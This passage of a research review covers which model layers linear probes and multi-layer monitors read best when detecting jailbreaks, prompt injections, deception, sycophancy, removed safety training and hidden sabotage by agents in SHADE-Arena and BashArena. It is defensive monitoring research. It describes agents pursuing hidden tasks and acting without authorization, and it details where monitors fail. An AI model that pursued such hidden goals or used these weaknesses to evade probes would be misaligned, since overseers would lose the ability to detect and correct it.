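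In Qwen3-4B, the probe's macro-F1 on the validation data rose through the early layers, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 (61% depth), and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. This 1.9-point gap is small, and picking the highest of many layers slightly exaggerates it. The gap is the same size as the margin of error for the probe's score on the separate test data (80.7 ± 1.9, 95% confidence interval), but comparing two layers on the same trajectories would be more precise, so the gap may be real. Probes tested on a benchmark that was left out of their training averaged only 62.6, a drop about ten times as large as the gap between layer 22 and the last layer.

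### Stopping at the layer the probe reads

Reading from the middle layer can save computation, even if it is barely more accurate. A model that runs only to supply hidden states to a probe can stop at the layer the probe reads (early exit). Stopping Qwen3-4B after layer 22 skips 14 of its 36 layers, or about 39% of the layer computation. Jiao and Anderson calculated this saving from the number of layers rather than by timing a shortened model.

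Stopping at the probed layer saves compute because the probe reads a separate copy of Qwen3-4B that processes the agent's transcript. A probe on the agent itself would not save compute this way, since the agent has to run all its layers to write its next token, but reading an earlier layer could raise the alarm slightly sooner.

The same probe can score a trajectory still in progress, because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. In one example, a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorization. The probe gave the trajectory a 0.81 probability of being unsafe after the patient's request alone, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have intervened before the agent acted. Jiao and Anderson note that trajectories in which the agent later refuses can also score high at this stage.

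### Late and last layers sometimes win

Training a model to give safety verdicts can move the best probe layer close to the output. After Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer "safe" or "unsafe", their chosen probe layer moved from 22 to 33 of 36 in Qwen and from 16 to 32 of 32 in Llama. The probes were about as accurate as the fine-tuned models' own answers (84.3 against 84.2 in Qwen, 85.4 against 85.8 in Llama). Odonnat and colleagues found a similar layer shift in fine-tuned vision models.

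Late layers can also do well without such training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, holding out each of 17 datasets in turn for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on layer 27 were 82.3% accurate and those on layer 31 (the last, counting from 0) were 81.8% accurate. Both had higher overall accuracy than probes on layers 19 to 25. This is the best evidence here against a general rule to read earlier, because the test data came from sources not used to train the probes.

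The late layers' advantage was largest on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections. More than 95% of its examples are malicious, so a probe that flags more prompts gets a higher accuracy. The best layer also varied between datasets, and the choice of token could matter far more than the choice of layer. At the last layer, accuracy on the harmful requests in HarmBench was 43% at the last token of the user's message and 65% at the final token before the model's reply. On a set of malicious emails, the last token of the user's message was better, with 71% against 29%.

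As in Jiao and Anderson's study, testing on new data affected performance more than depth did. The AUROC of Fomin's last-layer probe fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe could therefore do well in cross-validation by recognizing a prompt's source.

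*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that probe AUROC on social media posts about self-harm increases with depth in four models. Each probe was trained and tested on posts from the same dataset, so this result is weaker evidence than Fomin's.

Depth can also matter more for detecting one property of a model than another. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behavior. Probes for harmful behavior did best around layers 32 to 48 and slightly worse in the last layers. Probes for the models' assessments of themselves had AUROCs above 0.9 from layer 8 onward, with almost no variation between layers.

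### Dangerous concepts behind a refusal

A model may refuse a harmful request while its hidden states still represent how to carry it out. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's earlier training affects how much of this content is readable. They took two copies of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes, trained one copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

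They read the hidden states with a Jacobian lens, which multiplies a hidden state by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final state, then applies the logit lens to the result. They kept the 20 highest-ranked words at each layer, and a language model counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. For example, "phishing" was among the top words at some layers while the model was refusing a request to deceive someone.

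The copies with harmful training generally had more of these words. The difference was close to zero at the first layer and grew in the intermediate and later layers. In the 4-billion-parameter model it peaked near the midpoint, at 0.255 words out of 20, while in the other two sizes it peaked closer to the output. Averaged between 45% and 90% depth, a range Yang and colleagues chose after looking at a pilot run, the difference was at most 0.106 words. They left the final block out of the comparison, so the study can't show whether the difference disappears in that block.

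The result also depends heavily on the lens. In one training run per model size, the difference was 0.100 to 0.121 words with the Jacobian lens, but −0.006 to 0.052 with the ordinary logit lens. The behavioral evidence doesn't depend on a lens. After both copies of the 4-billion-parameter model received 200 further harmful examples, the one with the earlier harmful training complied with 45% of harmful requests and the other with 33%.

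### Kinds of harm and languages

One layer may not suit every kind of harm. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into features people can often interpret. They measured how strongly features related to harm responded to requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. The responses were weak at layer 3. At layer 7, the responses to drugs and phishing were strong. Phishing was strongest at layer 11, where the response to disinformation also rose. At layer 15, the responses to malware, drugs and phishing were all high.

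This evidence is only suggestive, because a strong response doesn't necessarily separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and the scale of the responses can differ between layers. No layer after 15 was included, so the true peaks could be deeper.

Li and colleagues also found differences between languages when they weakened or strengthened one layer at a time and counted how many harmful requests the model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 was important in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. In Qwen3-32B, the most important layer across languages was 42 of 64. These results show at which layers refusals are easiest to change, but a probe may detect harm best at other layers.

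### Two modified models that no layer exposed

Sometimes no choice of layer helps. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, looked for models whose safety training had been removed or weakened. The method takes 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the average hidden states of the harmful and harmless prompts, then measures how many standard deviations apart the two groups are along it. A model passes if they are more than 3.5 standard deviations apart at the best layer between 40% and 80% depth.

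Two modified models passed even though they complied with all or nearly all of 20 harmful requests. One was a version of Gemma-2-9B with its refusals removed, and the other was DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of Llama-3.1-8B. Messenger repeated the measurement at every layer from 20% to 90% depth. The separation in DarkIdol never fell below 4.01. The modified Gemma closely matched the original at every layer, and their lowest values, 3.12 and 3.21, came at the same layer. Any threshold that caught the modified version would probably have flagged the original too.

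Comparing a model's direction with the original model's direction exposed the modified Gemma but not DarkIdol. The result of this test depended on the layer. The cosine between the two Gemma directions fell to 0.70 in the middle layers, below the test's limit of 0.8, but it was 0.83 at the layer with the best separation, where the modified model would have passed.

Messenger didn't measure the last 10% of the network, but guesses that DarkIdol's changes may be in the last block or the unembedding. The result is encouraging for monitors that look for harmful requests, because both models still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones after they stopped refusing.

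### Best depths compared

The gap in this table is the best layer's score minus the last layer's. Where a paper counts layers from 0, the depth percentages are about three points too low. The largest gaps come from Kendall's τ, which doesn't use a trained probe. For the trained probes with exact scores for both layers, the gap is at most two percentage points.

| Task | Model | Best depth | Gap to last layer | Study |
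|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, Kendall's τ | Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 0.118 AUROC | Nikolenko and colleagues |
| Harmful prompts, Kendall's τ | Qwen3-8B | 56% | 0.070 AUROC | Nikolenko and colleagues |
| Harmful prompts, Kendall's τ | Gemma-7B | 54% | 0.279 AUROC | Nikolenko and colleagues |
| Harmful prompts, average entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Last layer | None | Nikolenko and colleagues |
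| Harmful prompts, average entropy | Gemma-7B | 54% | 0.033 AUROC | Nikolenko and colleagues |
| Harmful intent | Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 | Flat from early layers on | Under 0.08 AUROC | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
| Malicious prompts, unseen datasets | Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 0.5 points of accuracy | Fomin |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss, Gemma-4 | Middle layer | Number not given | *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* |
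| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 | Early layers | Number not given | *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* |
| Unsafe agent trajectories | Qwen3-4B | 61% | 1.9 points of macro-F1 | Jiao and Anderson |
| Unsafe agent trajectories | Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | Number not given | Jiao and Anderson |
| The same, after safety fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | 92% | Number not given | Jiao and Anderson |
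| The same, after safety fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | Last layer | None | Jiao and Anderson |
| Harmful behavior after narrow fine-tuning | Emergently misaligned models | Layers 32 to 48 | Slight, number not given | *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* |
| Dangerous concepts behind refusals | Qwen1.5-4B | About 50% | Last layer not compared | Yang and colleagues |
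| Feature responses by kind of harm | Llama-3.1-8B | Varies, layers 7 to 15 | Last layer not measured | Li and colleagues |
| Removed safety training, by separation | DarkIdol, modified Gemma-2-9B | None from 20% to 90% | Last layer not measured | Messenger |

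## Interventions: does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can read a feature that the model does not use in its reasoning. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, a and b, which are both 1 when a statement is true and both −1 when it is false. If later layers compute the answer from a alone, a probe on b still classifies every statement correctly. Only an intervention shows that the model does not use b, because switching a from 1 to −1 changes the model's answer and switching b does not.

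Researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, often the average state when the property is present minus the average when it is absent. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard patching procedure. The model answers correctly in a clean run and fails in a corrupted run, where the input is changed. Researchers then replace one activation in the corrupted run with its counterpart from the clean run. If the correct answer returns, that activation carries information the model needs for the task.

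A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes when steering, so an effect is weak evidence that the model uses a property unless random directions of the same length have a weaker effect. A null result doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, either. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer changed the hidden states there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behavior stayed the same. Steering at a range of layers did change the output.

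### The normalised indirect effect

Bajwa and Poesio measured steering with the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which compares the effect of steering with the difference between real examples. For deception, the model reads a transcript and then a question asking whether the assistant was deceptive. Let PD be the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". Then

NIE = (PD_s − PD₀) / (PD₁ − PD₀)

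where PD₀ is the average for honest transcripts, PD₁ the average for deceptive ones, and PD_s the average for honest transcripts under steering.

Suppose PD₀ is −0.6, PD₁ is 0.2, and steering raises the honest transcripts to −0.2. The NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so steering closed half the gap. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, 1 means it closed the full gap, and a negative value means it moved the judgement the wrong way.

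The NIE can look large when the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of transcript to begin with. For high-stakes conversations similar to the training data, the NIE ranged from −4.30 under the strongest negative push to 1.57 under the strongest positive one, a span of 5.87 gaps. PD can only vary between −1 and 1, so the gap was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. The NIE of 1.57 was therefore a change of at most 0.54 in PD.

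### Different layers for detection and steering

Bajwa and Poesio chose the steering layers separately from the detection layers, which they had selected by sweeping Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they added the difference between the average states with and without the behavior, then picked the five neighbouring layers with the largest total NIE.

The table also shows the results of steering by one full difference between the averages on new data. The last column gives scores from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model's own replies showed the behavior, first without steering and then with it.

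| Behavior and test data | Best detection layer | Best steering layers | NIE | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same reply under different prompts | 12 (38% depth) | 11–15 (34–47%) | 0.00 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| Deception, role-playing | 12 (38%) | 11–15 (34–47%) | 0.13 | 6.7 → 7.1 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 20 (63%) | 6–10 (19–31%) | 0.72 | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 19 (59%) | 6–10 (19–31%) | −0.92 | 1.0 → 9.4 |

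For high stakes and sycophancy, the best detection layer came nine or ten layers after the last steering layer. The test favors early layers, so this doesn't mean that the model stops using the property after layer 10. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens but read the answer at a later token, so the change could reach the answer only through attention in later layers. Csordás and colleagues found that later tokens make little use of what the second half of the network computes at earlier ones.

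The direction that detects a property best may be a poor one for steering. On the real conversations, a logistic probe detected high stakes better than the difference between averages did (AUROC 0.774 against 0.737), but steering along the probe's weights gave an NIE of only 0.12, compared with 0.72 for the difference between averages. Sycophancy was an exception, since steering worked best there with the weights of a probe that had learned which tokens to attend to.

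The high-stakes layer also differs from the one in earlier work. McKenzie and colleagues used the same training data but chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which is 39% depth, compared with 63% in the smaller model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may represent the stakes at an earlier relative depth. But the two studies also used different kinds of probe and different scores to choose their layers, so model size may not be the reason. Whatever the reason, the relative depth did not carry over, and a developer who copied the 39% figure to the smaller model would read layer 12 instead of layer 20.

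### Changed judgements, unchanged behavior

Steering often changed how the model judged a transcript without changing what it wrote. On the real conversations, doubling the steering strength raised the NIE to 1.34, but the behavior score rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. The results were more consistent on conversations like the training data, where the same steering raised the score from 4.1 to 7.5.

In the sycophancy test, steering made the replies look far more sycophantic but moved the model's judgement in the wrong direction. The replies' coherence also fell from 8.2 to 4.2 out of 10. At twice the steering strength, the replies were incoherent and the sycophancy score fell back to 1.0. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned the scores, and Bajwa and Poesio did not check them against human ratings. They also did not report results from steering along random directions, so some of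 these effects may come from disturbing the model rather than from the property itself.

*Rift* reports a similar mismatch for lies. A direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it to Qwen2.5-1.5B did not produce coherent lies. Subtracting it while the model was lying failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts. Roy and colleagues' hallucination probes also detected wrong answers but could not correct them.

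### Properties that steer best in late layers

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering for emotion in three models that process text, audio and images. The best layer for a probe was at 100%, 81% and 29% depth, while the best layer for steering was at 74%, 48% and 54%. They conclude that steering works in the same range of depths whatever the architecture. Three models are weak evidence for that, and steering several layers at once had little effect on the third, MiniCPM-o-4.5.

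They also report that steering at the right depth was 26 times as effective as steering at the best probe layer, but this compares steering four layers together with steering one alone. Steering a single layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B increased joyful text by 0.15 at layer 18 and by 0.02 at layer 27, the last layer (counting from 0). The difference is sevenfold, but with 30 prompts neither effect was clearly above zero. A larger sweep found an effect of 0.19 at layer 18 and almost none in the last three layers.

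Weak steering at the last layer is unsurprising, even where a probe reads the emotion well, because steering there can only directly raise or lower the scores of particular words.

Late layers are among the best places to steer the output language. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found that switching Qwen 3.5-2B from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of 24. At layer 18, a push along the language direction made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a push of the same length in a random direction. Switching from Chinese to English worked over a wider range of layers, and the effective range differed between models.

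Refusals are also easy to read and change near the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B just before it answered factual questions. The probe for whether the model would refuse or invent an answer was most accurate at the last layer, with an AUROC of 0.944, while the probe for whether the answer would be correct peaked mid-network. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction in a late layer made most of the invented answers begin like refusals.

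Only about a third of those replies became real refusals. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the opening words without changing the hidden states. Pushing the hidden states the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls how a reply begins rather than which facts the model can recall. The model uses this late-layer property to choose words.

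### A perfect probe that may only recognise the dataset

A probe can classify types of reasoning with 100% accuracy without detecting the reasoning itself. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems to Qwen3-14B, of three kinds: deduction (drawing a necessary conclusion), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). Probes at the last token of the prompt were near chance in early layers and reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the network represents the type of reasoning most clearly at 80% depth.

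But each kind of problem came from a different benchmark, so the probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark. For example, the abduction problems had two answer options and the others had four. Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict the hidden states from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the reply. They subtracted these predictions from the actual states and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

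Subtracting each benchmark's average would have reduced the probe's accuracy to chance whatever the original probe had read. Suppose the model does represent the kind of reasoning, with a coordinate that averages 5 for deduction, 0 for induction and −5 for abduction. Because each kind of reasoning corresponds to exactly one benchmark, the subtraction makes all three average 0. The result shows that these data can't separate reasoning from format, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the geometry is entirely a product of format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may have removed some genuine signal.

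Their steering test doesn't have this problem. On problems the model had got wrong, they pushed its states from the average for one kind of reasoning towards the average for another. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five random directions doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With at most 15 problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives no reason to think the model uses the geometry the probe found.

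The same risk applies at every depth. When labels coincide with datasets, a layer sweep may simply find the layer where the datasets are easiest to tell apart.

### Where models resolve two-step questions

Two-step questions allow a stricter test because researchers know in advance which intermediate result the model needs. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any steps, a model can first find John Lennon (the bridge entity) and then Yoko Ono.

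Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, copied hidden states from such questions into another prompt, which led the model to describe what each state represented. They looked for the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared in questions the model answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Final answer |
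|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28% depth) | 16.2 (51%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |

The bridge entity came first in every model, although the method found it in only 46% to 75% of these questions. Biran and colleagues then tested questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall both facts. They copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the second step. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. That figure includes every question for which any pair of layers worked, so a fixed pair would correct fewer.

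Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured when the second step of a two-step question reads the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step. For a question about the head of state of a person's country, Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the country's description with the model's own state for the country's name. In two Qwen models, this raised accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26, nearly as high as the 0.22–0.34 from naming the country outright. In Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement worked in layers 2 to 10 of 28 and failed in late layers.

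The second step kept reading the bridge entity well after that. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking attention to it only from layer 24 onward preserved at least 90% of the correct answers, while blocking it earlier lost more of them. In Llama-3-8B, the corresponding layer was 18 of 32. A model can therefore still use a state at a depth where it is too late to introduce a new one.

Shi also found that a model can state a fact without reasoning from it. Models fine-tuned on a new fact, such as a change of citizenship, recalled it 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that built on it. On fill-in-the-blank versions of these questions, replacing the bridge state with the state for the new country raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Using the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. So a probe that found the new fact near the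 output would show what the model was going to say, but not which fact it was reasoning with.

Other patching experiments point to similar depths. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), models looked up chains of facts in a prompt and wrote down each step. Patching had the most effect in early and middle layers. It had no effect by layer 20 of 36 in one model and by layers 12 to 16 of 28 in another. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the second step begins at layer 6 in a small transformer trained on two-step questions.

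*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) adds a control, in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Patching in a different intermediate entity redirected the final answer of ten-step chains, but patching in the same entity, reached by a different route, preserved the answer in over 98% of cases. The answer therefore depended on the entity and not just on the disturbance caused by patching.

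In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 8B followed the expected order on two-step questions, with the bridge entity appearing at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, however, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and deeper layers select among them. An answer that is readable in an early layer may therefore be a likely guess rather than the result of working through every step.

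*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested both probing and patching on the same layers of gpt-oss-20B. It had the model judge whether solutions were valid, then patched in activations from an invalid solution one layer at a time. The verdict often flipped when early layers were patched, but patching there is much like replacing the text. It also flipped reasonably often at the layers where probes could best tell valid from invalid solutions.

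### Testing for a choice before the model makes it

A safety monitor would ideally detect a harmful plan before the model acts on it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for testing claims about such early detection, separates three questions: whether the hidden states contain information about a possible future, whether the model is actively working out that future, and whether the information influences the choice. Each needs its own evidence. A probe can address the first question, but only an intervention can establish whether the information influences the choice.

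Sion's experiments show how hard it is to establish even the first. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of branching routes and chose between two actions, and a probe was tested on whether it could identify a state on the route the model had not chosen. The probe was right on both problems in 2.0% of 293 matched pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice. But the probe could not identify even labels written in the prompt, so its failure revealed little about the model.

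A better probe reached 68.8% on development data, but a control that used process of elimination was right for 81.8% of pairs. Only two states were possible at that point on the routes, so the control identified the one on the chosen route and picked the other.

Sion therefore designed pairs of problems in which the chosen action and the representations of the candidate states stayed the same, but a different unchosen route led to the reward. The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, not clearly above the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.18). The same kind of probe could pick out a state on the chosen route from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, so it was not simply insensitive. The model could still have a representation that this probe can't read. Sion did not run the causal tests, so we don't know whether such representations guide the model's choices.

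### Is reasoning easier to read in earlier layers?

The patching results support part of the claim that probes can read a model's reasoning more easily before the final layer. When a model answers a short factual question without writing out its reasoning, it forms the intermediate result in the early or middle layers, so replacing that result in a late layer usually doesn't change the answer.

But these experiments show where the model uses a result, not where a probe reads it best. A bridge entity formed at layer 9 may remain in the residual stream until the last layer. A direct test would train probes for bridge entities at different layers, on questions where the entity can't be guessed from the wording. The claim is plausible but unproven for unwritten intermediate steps. It doesn't hold for everything a monitor might detect, since Kazei's refusal probe did best at the last layer.

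A monitor can also work with a signal that the model doesn't use, as long as the signal reliably accompanies the behavior. But further training could remove that signal without changing the behavior. This is less likely to happen with a feature that the model depends on, so a successful intervention is a good reason to trust a probe, whatever layer it reads.

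## Monitors that read several layers

Most of the probes described so far read a single layer, so their developers had to commit to one depth. Reading several layers reduces the risk of choosing a poor one, and it can combine evidence that no single layer contains. It is harder to tell how much the extra layers contribute, because multi-layer monitors often also read more tokens, have more weights or learn from more data than the probes they replace.

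### Ways to combine layers

The simplest method trains a separate probe on each layer and averages the outputs. For K layers,

p = (1/K) Σ σ(w_ℓ·h(ℓ) + b_ℓ)

A layer whose probe has learned almost nothing adds only noise to this average. *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study by FAR.AI, therefore drops any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more, since always predicting 50% on balanced data gives a loss of 0.69 (ln 2). Another option is stacking, in which a second logistic regression learns how much weight to give each layer's score.

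Concatenation joins the hidden states end to end and trains one linear probe on the long vector:

p = σ(W·[h(ℓ₁); h(ℓ₂); …; h(ℓ_K)] + b)

The product W·[…] is still a sum of one score per layer, but training now fits all the weights together, so one layer can correct another. Suppose d is 1 for a lie and −1 for an honest reply, and t is 2 or −2 depending on the topic, with all four combinations equally common. Layer 10 stores d + t, and layer 30 stores only t. A probe on layer 10 gives lies the scores 3 and −1 and honest replies 1 and −3, for an AUROC of 0.75. A probe on layer 30 does no better than chance, so averaging or stacking the two probes still gives 0.75. A concatenated probe with weights 1 and −1 computes (d + t) − t = d and classifies every reply correctly.

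A third approach follows a prompt's path through the layers. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, give each layer a signed margin m_ℓ, which is positive on the safe side of that layer's boundary and negative on the unsafe side. They then summarise the sequence of margins with quantities such as

- the share of layers where m_ℓ < 0,
- the total distance on the unsafe side, Σ max(0, −m_ℓ),
- the total movement towards the unsafe side, Σ max(0, m_ℓ − m_{ℓ+1}).

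A prompt with margins 1, 0.5, −1, −2 and −1.5 across five layers is on the unsafe side in three of them. Its distances past the boundary add up to 4.5, and its changes from layer to layer add up to 3.5. A prompt with margins 3, 2.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 changes by the same total but never crosses the boundary. Sim and Park compute margins in three ways (from the average safe and unsafe states, from nearest neighbours, and from a linear probe) and summarise each with 13 numbers. A logistic regression on the resulting 39 numbers gives the final score.

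Attention lets the monitor learn which tokens and layers to read. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, do this in two stages. In each layer, a small scoring function gives every token's hidden state x_i a weight, and the weighted sum becomes that layer's summary:

s_i = tanh(w·x_i), α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), v = Σ α_i x_i

The same calculation then combines the layer summaries into one vector for a linear classifier. Because tanh keeps every s_i between −1 and 1, no layer can receive more than 21% of the weight when there are 29 summaries (28 layers and the embedding), so this design can't select a single layer. A larger version replaces the scoring function with multi-head attention, the mechanism transformers use.

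The largest of FAR.AI's four probe designs, the axial probe, is a small transformer. It shrinks each hidden state to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer. In each of its four blocks, every position first takes in information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then from the other layers at the same token. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, each block makes about 6 million comparisons, compared with 36 million if every state attended to every other.

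### What the extra layers add

Sim and Park ran the most direct comparison, using nine models of 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven sets of safe and unsafe prompts. The main probes all read the last token of the prompt. The last column gives results when the researchers trained on six of the sets and tested on the seventh.

| Probe | AUROC, same sets | Unsafe prompts caught at 3% false positives | AUROC, unseen set |
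|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.933 | Not given | Not given |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.842 |
| Stacked class-mean directions | 0.911 | 46.6% | 0.889 |
| Recurrent network on layer-to-layer changes | 0.945 | 56.7% | 0.897 |
| Stacked linear probes | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.889 |
| Path summaries | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.898 |

Moving from the final layer to the best layer gained 0.008 on average. The gain was about 0.015 in the three Gemma models and at most 0.005 in the other six. Reading more layers gained another 0.013 or 0.014, and this benefit was clearer at the low false positive rate.

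The gain on unseen sets was larger but uneven. Path summaries raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.990 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, but only from 0.754 to 0.763 on BeaverTails, a set with human safety labels. Sim and Park chose the best single layer using only the six training sets, so part of the gap may exist because that layer suited the training sets better than the unseen ones. A multi-layer probe reduces the risk of such a mismatch.

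Reading more layers doesn't help if the monitor combines them badly. Stacked class-mean directions did worse than the best single layer on familiar data. Meyoyan and Del Corro found something similar with Llama-3.2-3B on WildGuardMix, a large set of safe and unsafe prompts. A classifier that used only the logits for the first reply token, which come from the final hidden state, had an F1 score of 83.8, while pooling all layers without learned weights scored 82.8. Learned weights raised the multi-layer score to 86.0, and multi-head attention raised it to 88.6.

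A prompt's position relative to the boundary also matters more than its path through the layers. Summaries of which side of the boundary a prompt was on, and how far from it, reached an AUROC of 0.954 when used alone. Summaries of movement between layers reached 0.900, and summaries of the path's general shape reached 0.851.

On unfamiliar data, the direction a probe uses at each layer can matter more than the number of layers. Sim and Park measured the gap between safe and unsafe prompts relative to the spread within each group. The gap shrank from 2.80 on the training sets to 0.85 on the three hardest unseen sets for trained linear probes, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for class-mean directions.

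In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on concatenated activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, a frontier model. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded whenever it read fewer. This is good evidence for reading many layers, although a probe that reads more layers also has more weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

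### FIBS and hidden sabotage

FAR.AI's researchers built FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, to train detectors of statements a model believes to be false. They labelled a reply false mostly when it contradicted something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on which model reads it. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by taking a conversation from an existing dataset and adding a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false answer.

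All four of their probe designs read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% depth. In Qwen3.5-397B these are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54 of 60. Two designs, one using linear probes and the other small neural networks, train a separate probe for each layer and average the results. Both read a single token. The other two, the axial probe and a covariance probe, read all the tokens in the last user message and reply. The covariance probe concatenates the six layers at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses the average of those numbers and how they vary together across tokens.

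The main test was SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task and in some runs also pursues a hidden one. After every action, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, while the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions reached 0.977. On BashArena, where agents have broad control of a computer, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

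The margin was wider at a 1% false positive rate. In SHADE-Arena, with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the covariance probe flagged 73% of the agent's actions from the start of the hidden task onward. The same model flagged 30% when it read its own transcript as a monitor. But the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so these detection rates are somewhat optimistic.

The best design depended on the model. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the axial and covariance probes caught 61% and 65% of these actions, compared with 16% for averaged linear probes. With Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, averaged linear probes caught 46% and the other two caught 29% to 30%. Every probe read the same six depths, so the choice of depths can't explain these differences.

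The main results and the appendix on probe design don't compare the probe with a single-layer version or test the effect of removing layers, so the gain over text monitors can't be attributed to reading several layers alone. The training data, the added question, the number of tokens and the size of the probe could also have contributed. The amount of training data clearly mattered, since SHADE-Arena scores were still improving when the training set reached 153,000 transcripts. None of the probes read deeper than 90% of the way through the network, so the study doesn't show whether adding the last layer would help.

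### Detecting a hidden goal

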